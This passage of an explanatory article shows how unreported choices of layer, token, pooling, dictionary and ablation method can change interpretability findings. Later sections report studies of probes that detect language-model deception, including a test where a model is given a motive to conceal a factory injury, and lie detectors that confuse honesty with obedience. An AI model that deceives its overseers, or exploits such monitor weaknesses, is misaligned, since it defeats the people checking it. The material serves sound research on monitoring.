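# How unreported choices of layer, token position, dictionary size and sparsity change interpretability results

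## Which choices does an interpretability study make before it has a result?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output by studying the numbers it computes on the way. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Sharkey and colleagues hope that a better understanding would let people watch AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predict how they will act in untested situations.

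A researcher studying the inside of a network has to decide which part of the network to examine, at which token, with what method, and how large an effect must be to count. The research question usually leaves these decisions open. An *analytic choice* is such a decision for which more than one option is defensible, and a *specification* is one complete combination of these choices. Papers often report only the specification used, so a reader cannot tell whether another would have led to the same claim.

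An invented study shows where the choices come up. A researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, as distinct from whether it answers truthfully. She uses Gemma 3 4B, a small model with published weights, in the version Google trained further to follow instructions. She collects a few thousand short statements, half of them true. For example, "The city of Paris is in France." is paired with "The city of Paris is in Italy." *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses statements of this kind, taken from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Each prompt in the invented study begins with a statement, followed by the same question: "Is this statement true? Answer yes or no:"

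### Which layer?

A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A layer in a transformer, the standard design, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. The running total for a token is its *residual stream*, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in a simplified form:

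$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + A + M$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ is the token's residual stream when it reaches a layer, $A$ is what attention adds to it, $M$ is what the MLP adds, and $h_{\text{after}}$ is what the next layer receives. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model of Poulis and colleagues, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers long, so a sentence of eight tokens produces 256 activations containing over a million numbers in total.

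Since every layer adds something, information about truth may be missing early on and present later, so researchers must choose which layers to examine. In their study of truth, Marks and Tegmark looked for the places where swapping activations changed the model's output. Poulis and colleagues report that other truth studies computed, at each layer, the distance between the average true and average false activations relative to the scatter within each group, and took a layer where that ratio was high. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) chooses the layer where its classifier does best in cross-validation, that is, on portions of the training data held back in turn. Researchers also commonly reuse a layer from earlier work. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses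 activations from Gemma-2-9b after layer 20 because an earlier paper had found that layer best for its own classifiers. Poulis and colleagues examine every layer.

The invented study uses layer 17, about halfway through the model. Layers 9, 22 and 29 would have been equally defensible, and Google has published tools for all four. Papers also number layers differently. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) counts from 0, so its layer 17 is the eighteenth block, while *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) counts from 1.

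### Which probe?

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a property, here whether the statement is true. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

For a three-number activation $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$, with weights $w = (0.5, 1, 2)$ and $b = -0.2$, the score is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Logistic regression, the best-known way to find $w$ and $b$, converts the score into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, here 0.69. It then adjusts the weights until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. Poulis and colleagues leave out $b$ and instead subtract the average training activation $\mu$ from every $x$. This gives the same kind of classifier, since $w \cdot (x - \mu) = w \cdot x - w \cdot \mu$ and the last term is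 a constant, like $b$. They call $w$ the truth direction at that layer.

There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This *difference of means* requires no fitting. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose two coordinates differ by the same amount between true and false statements, but one varies much more within each group. The difference of means weights them equally, while logistic regression gives more weight to the one that varies less. Which method is better depends on whether the researcher wants a good detector or a plain description of how the two groups differ.

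*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares those two probes with a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, and a small neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between measuring what the activations encode and letting the probe learn the task itself. This problem grows as probes become more flexible. A powerful enough classifier could work out the truth from activations that merely encode the words "Paris" and "Italy". The invented study uses logistic regression, and the obvious alternative is the difference of means.

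The study must also choose a metric for the probe. This is usually AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The alternative, accuracy, requires a cut-off score, and Bajwa and Poesio avoid it because no single cut-off is comparable between the two kinds of probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim add a stricter measure, the share of positive examples that a probe detects when it wrongly flags only 1% of the negative ones.

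### Which tokens?

So far $x$ has been one activation, but the statement has many, and the rest of the prompt has more. A study therefore has to choose which activations the probe can use, a set that Bajwa and Poesio call a detection mask. In one of their set-ups, an opening instruction tells the model to be honest or deceptive. A probe with access to the instruction could classify correctly just by detecting that word, so the mask in their sample pair covers only 7 of the 56 tokens. In another set-up, they exclude the markers that a chat template inserts around every message, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical across the two classes.

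In the Gemma study, the researcher can let the probe read activations from the statement alone or from the whole prompt. In a transformer that generates text, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activations on the statement are the same whatever question follows. At the final colon, the model has processed the question and is about to answer, so a probe there might detect the coming "yes" instead of anything about Paris. Probing only the statement avoids this, though a researcher studying how the model judges truth when asked could reasonably choose the colon.

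*Pooling* is the rule that turns activations or probe scores at many tokens into one value. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's value. The argument for it is that attention only looks backward, so only the last position has access to the entire input (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). Poulis and colleagues read the final token for the same reason, and in their data it is always a full stop. Mean pooling averages over the tokens, and max pooling takes the highest value. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens, while taking the maximum keeps that signal but is more sensitive to outliers.

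The way a study combines a probe's token scores can change the classification. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the probe scores the words of "The city of Paris is in France." at 0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.9, and the full stop at 0.6. The last-token score is 0.6, the mean is 0.7 and the maximum is 2.9. With a cut-off of 1, only max pooling classifies the sentence as true.

"Max pooling" can refer to two different procedures. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, score every token and take the highest score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* describes taking the highest value of each coordinate across the tokens, which yields one composite vector for the probe to score. For two tokens with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the token scores are 1 and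 −1, so the first procedure returns 1. The second procedure scores the composite vector $(1, 1)$ and returns 0. Averaging avoids this ambiguity because a linear probe's score on the average activation equals the average of its token scores.

McKenzie and colleagues also list pooling rules that are intermediate between these. One takes the maximum of a rolling average over a few neighbouring tokens. Another, attention pooling, trains a second set of weights that determines how much each token contributes. The invented study uses the activation at the full stop.

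### Which dictionary?

A probe can only find a property that the researcher thought of beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that a researcher trains to rebuild activations from a small number of active units, drawn from a large dictionary. The idea behind it is that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and has many more concepts than it has dimensions, but uses only a few at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the activation at the token "Canada", which might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The SAE's job is to recover those vectors. It has an encoder and a decoder:

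$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $a$ of mostly zero entries. Here $\sigma$ sets small or negative entries to zero, unlike the $\sigma$ in logistic regression. The decoder then multiplies each non-zero entry by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

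Each entry of $a$ is a *latent*. Many papers use the word "feature", but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use that word only for the human concept that a latent may or may not capture, as do Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. The distinction matters for the Gemma study, which is meant to find out whether some latent deserves the name "truth".

Two numbers describe the dictionary. Its *width* is the number of latents it contains. Its *L0* is the average number of latents that are active, meaning above zero, per token. A researcher fixes the width before training starts. How she sets L0 depends on the type of SAE. In a TopK model she sets it directly, since $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and discards the rest. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of activations at once, so that individual tokens can use more or fewer latents while the average stays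 at $k$. Other types control L0 through a penalty in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and $\lVert a \rVert_0$, or L0, counts the active latents. A larger $\lambda$ penalises each active latent more, which lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction. This is the loss for a JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own threshold and outputs zero below it. The loss for early SAEs penalised the sum of the entries of $a$ instead, which also discourages large values. With either penalty, the researcher tunes $\lambda$ and checks the resulting L0. McDougall and colleagues shorten this search by penalising the squared distance between L0 and a target value.

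Few people train their own dictionaries, so in practice they choose from those already released. For the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B, McDougall and colleagues offer twelve dictionaries at each of layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, with widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million, each at an L0 of 10, 50 or 150. On the download page, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google recommends one of the two middle widths and a medium L0 for most purposes, but adds that this may vary with the use. The Qwen Team's SAEs cover every layer of seven models, with $k$ at 50 or 100 and, for most of them, 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. The invented study follows Google's advice and uses 64,000 latents at an L0 of 50.

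She still has to find the truth latent among the 64,000. The natural rule is to take the latent whose average activation differs most between true and false statements. Tyagi and Heimersheim use this rule to pick 1,024 latents and then train a probe on them. They note that latents differ in scale, so one with large values can rank first without separating the classes well. Alternatively, a second language model can read the texts on which each latent is strongly active and write a short description, and the researcher can search the descriptions for something like "true statements". Both methods depend on where she reads the latent. When comparing benchmarks, the Qwen Team looks only at the last token of each sample, while Bolik and colleagues count a latent as active for a word if it is active on any of the word's tokens. The invented study continues to read activations at the full stop.

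### Which intervention?

A high probe score or a promising latent doesn't show that the model uses the information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe is evidence of a correlation. The researcher therefore changes something inside the model and checks whether the answer changes.

*Ablation* means removing or replacing part of a model's computation to see how the output changes. To ablate latent $i$, she replaces its value $a_i$ with some other value $a_i'$ and adds the difference, along the latent's own direction $d_i$, to the residual stream:

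$$x' = x + (a_i' - a_i)\,d_i$$

The later layers then run as usual. She must choose a value for $a_i'$. Zero is the simplest choice, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeat an objection from earlier work that zero is an arbitrary point and can push a model into states it never normally reaches. Using the average over all the statements keeps the model closer to its normal states and removes only what varies from one statement to the next. She must also decide whether to make the change at the full stop or at every token, and how to measure the result. She could use the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", or the probability of the right answer. Suppose an ablation cuts the logit difference from 4 to 1, a loss of three quarters. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers,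 the probability of "yes" falls from 0.98 to 0.73, a loss of about one quarter.

*Activation patching* is ablation that inserts the activation from a run on a different input. The researcher runs the model on the sentence that places Paris in Italy, stores the activation at the full stop, and puts it into the run on the sentence about France. If the answer flips to "no", that activation carries whatever distinguishes the two sentences. She can insert the whole activation or only its component along the truth direction. She can also put the "true" activation into the "false" run, which may give a different result. If two parts of the model each carry the information, damaging one may change nothing, while restoring one may be enough to bring back the right answer. For the single latent, patching adds a third option for $a_i'$, the latent's value on the partner sentence.

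A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, such as the attention heads and MLPs that retrieve the location of Paris and move it to the final token. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full model, a property called *faithfulness*. If the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit alone gives 3.4, the circuit recovers 85%. Miller and colleagues break this test down into six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what value to insert, at which tokens, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they tabulate made the same six choices. The second choice affects what is tested, because ablating a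 component (a node) changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating a connection (an edge) changes what only one of them receives. Before running the test, the researcher also chooses a cut-off for including components in the circuit, such as keeping every component whose ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 5%, or by at least 10%.

### How many specifications is that?

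The table collects the invented study's choices. The last column multiplies the options as the study goes along.

| Choice | Options | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 9, 17, 22, 29 | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens the probe may read | statement; whole prompt | 2 | 8 |
| Pooling | last token; mean; maximum | 3 | 24 |
| Type of probe | logistic regression; difference of means | 2 | 48 |
| SAE width | 16,000; 64,000; 256,000; 1 million | 4 | 192 |
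| SAE L0 | 10; 50; 150 | 3 | 576 |
| How to find the latent | largest difference in average activation; written descriptions | 2 | 1,152 |
| Replacement value | zero; average; value from the partner sentence | 3 | 3,456 |
| Tokens to change | full stop; all | 2 | 6,912 |
| Measure of the answer | logit difference; probability | 2 | 13,824 |
| Units of the circuit | nodes; edges | 2 | 27,648 |
| Cut-off for membership | 5%; 10% | 2 | 55,296 |

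Twelve choices with at most four options each give 55,296 specifications. Statisticians call this kind of mostly invisible decision tree the "garden of forking paths". *Garden of forking paths*, by Azevedo and Elsherif, traces the phrase to Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

The total applies to the study's full claim, that Gemma represents truth at some layer, in an identifiable latent, which it uses through a particular circuit. That claim depends on every row. Testing only whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones involves the first four rows and 48 specifications. The total would be larger if the table also varied choices it holds fixed, including the model, the statements, the wording of the question and the use of AUROC, or let the SAE's layer differ from the probe's. It would be smaller if weaker options were dropped, which a researcher may have good reasons to do. Following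 Google's advice on width and L0 would alone reduce the twelve dictionaries at each layer to two, and the total to 9,216.

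## How can an unreported choice change a conclusion?

Psychology went through a reproducibility crisis in the early 2010s, according to Bell and Kampman's *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021). Critics blamed researchers who tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Gelman and Loken's *The garden of forking paths* (2013) argues that a study can mislead even if the researcher ran only one analysis.

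Their argument turns on the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. That probability covers data the researcher never saw, so it depends on what she would have done with those data. Gelman and Loken write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the analytic choices and $T$ for the test result, and distinguish four procedures:

- $T(y)$: there is only one possible test.
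- $T(y;\phi)$: several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- $T(y;\phi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think much of psychology fits $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the choice of test depends on the data. One example is a 2013 study that found women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. A pattern in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which it defined as peak fertility, with all other days. Another study, in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers were not fishing for a result. The researchers didn't notice they were making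 choices because each one seemed like the only sensible option given the data.

The same thing could easily happen in the hypothetical Gemma study. The researcher could justify max pooling by saying that the truth signal appears at only a few tokens, or mean pooling by saying that averaging removes noise. Both are good reasons, so she could defend whichever method showed the signal.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of this kind of flexibility. For each of several scenarios they simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, starting from 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one analysis reached p < .05. A single fixed analysis does so 5% of the time. Choosing between two correlated outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per condition and testing again raised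 it to 7.7%, optionally adjusting for gender to 11.7%, and optionally dropping one of three conditions to 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment with the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = .040). The short write-up mentions 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. The full write-up lists 34 students, a third song, about ten other questions, and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the effect was not significant (p = .33).

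The 60.7% figure describes a researcher who uses every free choice in small samples. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, though *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the paper as though it gave one. Gelman and Loken expect little trouble when real differences and samples are both large, as they are in some interpretability results.

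A choice can change a conclusion in at least three ways. In *selection*, a researcher reports the best of many results, and that result was best partly by luck. In a *changed question*, different options measure different things, so two studies can disagree and both be right. In *choice by the object under study*, the researcher sets a rule, and the data or the dictionary determine which option it gives.

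### Selection

Suppose a model has 26 layers, and a researcher trains a probe at each one with four pooling rules: last token, mean, maximum, and maximum of a rolling average. That makes 104 probes. Suppose also that the activations contain no information about the property, so every probe is guessing. She tests them on 100 statements, half of them true. A guessing probe has an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of

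$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. If the probes' errors are independent, the best of 104 lies on average about 2.52 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected accuracy is

$$0.5 + 2.52 \times 0.05 \approx 0.63$$

If 104 probes all guess at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one reaches 60% accuracy. A reader told only that a probe at layer 14 scored 63% might calculate that a guessing probe does this well about 0.6% of the time. That figure is correct if the probe was chosen in advance, but too low if it was the best of 104.

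A larger test set reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With 2,000 statements, the standard deviation is 1.1 points and the best probe scores about 53%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several independent scores from one distribution is higher, on average, than a typical score whenever the scores vary.

Replication doesn't necessarily expose the error. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) studies what happens when a second team collects new data and repeats the whole search. The highest of many chance scores is quite predictable, so the two teams report similar numbers. In the example, the second team would also find a probe at about 63%, but the chance that it would have the same layer and pooling rule is only about 1 in 104.

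Real probes aren't independent. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, probes at neighbouring layers tend to get the same statements wrong. Biau splits each option's error into a part shared by all the options and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so picking the best one can't exploit it. If every pair of options has correlation $\rho$, the average excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it:

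| Test statements | Standard deviation of one probe | Best of 104, independent | Best of 104, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 52.8% | 51.4% |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Mania and colleagues think this similarity helps explain why years of reusing the same test images did so little damage.

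Reporting a probe's accuracy at its best-scoring layer can overstate that accuracy. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 12 layers for facts about the spelling of words, with 800 examples per task. Accuracy at the best layer was only 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The effect is much larger when the test set is tiny and the search is long. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

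With several hundred test examples, choosing among a dozen layers is a minor worry, but choosing among SAE latents is a bigger one because there are so many. If none of the 64,000 latents in the Gemma study tracked truth, about 3,200 would still pass a test at p < .05. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries. In its example, the method selects 129 latents with that limit set at 10%.

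For probes, there is a simpler fix. The researcher sets aside some statements as validation data, uses them to choose the layer and pooling rule, and then tests the chosen probe once on statements she didn't use to choose it. In the example, the chosen probe still scores about 63% on the validation data, but its expected test accuracy is 50%, however many probes she compared, because luck on one set of statements doesn't carry over to another. This is why Bajwa and Poesio confine their cross-validation to the training data. The researcher tests only once because, if a poor score led her to try another layer, the test set would become part of the search.

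### A changed question

Biau's proof that fresh data removes the bias requires every option, if fixed in advance, to approach the same true value as the data grow. Biau calls this condition a modelling benchmark and does not claim that it holds for every set of analyses. It often fails when the options are different layers or tokens, because these contain different information.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether larger models represent a word's last letter better, using 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One probe read the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.47 with the logarithm of model size, which was not statistically significant (p = .066). Another probe read the last token of the prompt 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', and its correlation was 0.73 (p = .002). The choice of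 prompt and token position would therefore determine whether a study reported reliable growth with model size.

Both answers are valid. Measurements at the word's tokens reflect what the model stores with the word, while measurements at the prompt's last token also reflect what the question leads the model to do. Acharya and colleagues had already chosen layers on held-out data, so layer selection can't explain the gap between them, and testing more words would only make both numbers more precise.

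Token position made an even larger difference for word length. At the word's last token, a probe for length did 0.3 points better than a baseline that used only which letters the word contains. At the end of a prompt that gave three worked examples and then asked for the length, the probe beat the baseline by 38 points. The better pooling method also depended on the property being probed. Reading only the word's last token worked better for its last letter (31 points above the baseline, against 18 for the mean over its tokens), but the mean worked better for its first letter.

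Sometimes a paper measures one thing and makes a claim about another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of layer and direction correlated at p < .05 with whether the review was positive. These correlations came from searching many combinations, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. But a probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. This shows only that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, and a larger test set would not make it evidence that the network computes sentiment.

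### Choice by the object under study

A researcher can fix a rule in advance and still not know which option she'll end up with. Rubin (2017), discussing Gelman and Loken's argument, gives the example of a rule to drop a questionnaire item if it makes the scale less consistent. Whether the item stays depends on the sample.

Researchers usually probe the layer with the best validation accuracy, and this rule can change a conclusion in the same way. Suppose it picks layer 17 for statements about cities and layer 22 for statements about animals, and the truth directions for the two topics differ. The researcher might conclude that the model represents truth differently for each topic. But she has changed the layer as well as the topic, and the directions might agree if she compared them at the same layer. The comparison can mislead her even if her test accuracies are correct. If the best layers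 really do differ, more validation data won't help, since the rule will pick the same two layers more reliably.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures how far a probe's AUROC drops when medical facts appear in a style other than textbook prose, and the result depends on which data are used to choose the layer. The average drop was 0.095 when each style had its own best layer, and it was similar when one layer was chosen for the best average over all four styles. It was 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook validation data. All three figures come from the same held-out facts, so the difference isn't caused by testing on the data used to choose the layer. The larger drop is the relevant one for someone who has only textbook examples and wants to use the probe on other text, while the smaller one better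 reflects how much information the activations contain.

A dictionary can also determine an option, for instance when a researcher tests each SAE latent at the token where it is most active.

A mismatch between the things being compared can overlap with selection when a researcher uses the same data to choose an option and to compute the result, as in Gelman and Loken's $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the analysis choice $\phi$ depends on the data $y$. A fresh test set removes the part of the result that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from the mismatch.

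### Why can a disclosed choice still mislead?

Simmons and colleagues propose disclosure as the remedy, including a rule that authors who adjust for a variable must also report the result without the adjustment. In the Beatles study, this rule exposes the problem because readers see that p is .040 with the adjustment and .33 without it. The statement "We used layer 17" discloses much less. Readers can't tell from it whether layer 17 was the only layer tried or the best of 26, or what layer 22 would have shown.

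Preregistration, which means recording the choice before the study, makes clear how the researcher made it. But Bell and Kampman point out that the conclusion still rests on one combination of analysis choices. Gelman (2024), in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, thinks it is good to analyse data in different ways, and that "The mistake is to choose just one."

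*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares how well a probe and a model's own answers can locate a vector added to the model's activations. With the vector added at layer 6 and a strength of 4, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. When the researchers chose the layer and strength that suited the model's answers, the model was right 89.6% of the time. They published both results and disclosed that they had picked the main setting after seeing the full sweep. If they had published only the first result, with its layer and strength, their description of the method would still have been accurate, but most readers would have wrongly concluded that the model can't report the information it has.

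## Does it matter which layer is probed?

The invented Gemma study uses layer 17, one of four defensible options. Whether another layer would have changed the researcher's result depends on what she claims. A probe can often separate true statements from false ones at many layers, but claims that truth "emerges at layer 12", or that layer 17 is the place to change the model's behaviour, are much more sensitive to the choice of layer.

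### How do researchers pick a layer?

Researchers usually keep the layer whose probe scores best on held-out data. This assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the probe will be used on, and that accuracy really peaks at one layer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports sentiment-probe accuracies for a small text model with 12 layers. Layer 8 scores highest at 84.7%, but layers 7 to 11 all score at least 84.0%, so a neighbouring layer could easily have scored highest on a slightly different sample.

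A second rule fixes the relative depth in advance. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds vectors to the activations about 67% of the way through every model (layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 54 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). This assumes that layers at the same relative depth do the same job in different models. The paper also found that its result held anywhere from 50% to 83% of depth, which is more informative than the rule.

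Researchers can also probe every layer and publish the whole curve. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for a probe that tracks how far a robot-control model has got in its task. The signal is absent in layers 0 to 4, appears around layers 5 and 6, stays level through the middle and deep layers, and drops at the final one. The researchers chose layer 10, but the curve shows that many other layers would have worked. If researchers sweep only some of their models, they have to assume that the results carry over to the rest. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies eight models but presents curves for only three, which the researchers combined with exploratory runs to choose layers for all eight. In Qwen-7B, AUROC reached 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer. The other two models stayed close to their peaks, so using the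 last layer would have made little difference for them.

### When does the layer decide the verdict?

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, asked whether lying on instruction and lying without being told to look alike inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the system prompt tells the model to answer honestly or deceptively. In the spontaneous setting, it only gives the model a motive to lie. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. A second language model labelled the spontaneous answers as honest or deceptive.

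Luikham trained probes in one setting and tested them in either the same setting or the other one. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers, so guessing would score 0.5. "Prompt" means the last token of the prompt, and "response" means the tokens of the model's answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 | Layer 40 |
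|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed (response) | Instructed (response) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous (response) | Instructed (response) | 0.870 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Spontaneous (response) | Spontaneous (response) | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Instructed (prompt) | Spontaneous (response) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Spontaneous (prompt) | Spontaneous (prompt) | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.541 | 0.556 |

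In the fourth row, the result depends on the layer. At layer 20 or 25, a researcher would conclude that a probe trained on instructed deception is useless for detecting spontaneous deception. At layer 35, the same method scores 0.873, and 0.914 and 0.892 with two other random seeds. The gap is far too large to be explained by picking the best of five layers.

A score of exactly 0.500 is a little suspicious, though. A probe that gives every answer the same label gets this score, and Luikham warns that balanced accuracy can hide this kind of collapse. The probe in the fourth row was trained on the last prompt token and tested on response tokens, where all its scores may have fallen on one side of the cut-off. If so, the probe at layer 20 might still rank deceptive answers above honest ones. AUROC would show this, but the layer-by-layer results are reported only in balanced accuracy. They are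 stronger evidence that the detector fails at layer 20 than that layer 20 lacks the information.

The rule for choosing a layer went wrong in the other 2026 study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The study tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. For each probe, it held back part of the probe's training data and used the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. This usually gave a layer between 18 and 34 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, but it gave layers 4 and 5 for two probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

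One of the two, RepE, learns from factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other, Self-Description, learns from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no. The rule probably selects early layers because these training tasks are too easy. If traces of the word "dishonest" are enough to separate the classes perfectly, many layers tie, and the rule takes the earliest. Von Klinski and colleagues replaced the two layers with 22 and 36, which scored best on a separate set of role-play examples, and published results for both the original and the replacement layers.

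The table gives AUROC, where 0 means that a probe always ranks the false answer as more truthful than the correct one. "Own prompt" keeps each answer with the system prompt that produced it. "Same character" places both answers after the same character's prompt, such as the flat-earther's. In the last three columns, the false answer is more probable, matches the character's private belief, or obeys a formatting instruction, respectively. In the formatting column, for example, the model is told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

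| Probe and layer | Own prompt | Same character | Probability | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| RepE, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-Description, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-Description, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

All ten scores are further from 0.5 at the later layer, so the signal is consistently stronger, but the results are not always better. RepE improves on the answers with their own prompts and gets slightly worse when both answers follow the same character. At layer 4, RepE appears to detect very little. At layer 22, it picks the wrong but obedient answer 83% of the time, which supports the diagnosis by von Klinski and colleagues that such probes confuse honesty with obeying instructions. Their diagnosis of RepE depends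 on the layer 22 result, but their wider conclusion, that existing lie detectors are unreliable, holds for these two probes at either layer.

The choice of layers can also change the result of a comparison between models. The growth with model size that Acharya and colleagues found when the prompt asked about a word's spelling occurs only in the later layers. When they restricted the probes to the first quarter of each network, the slopes were indistinguishable from zero on all four tasks where the question mattered, so a study that probed only early layers would have reported that larger models are no better.

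### How much does the layer matter on average?

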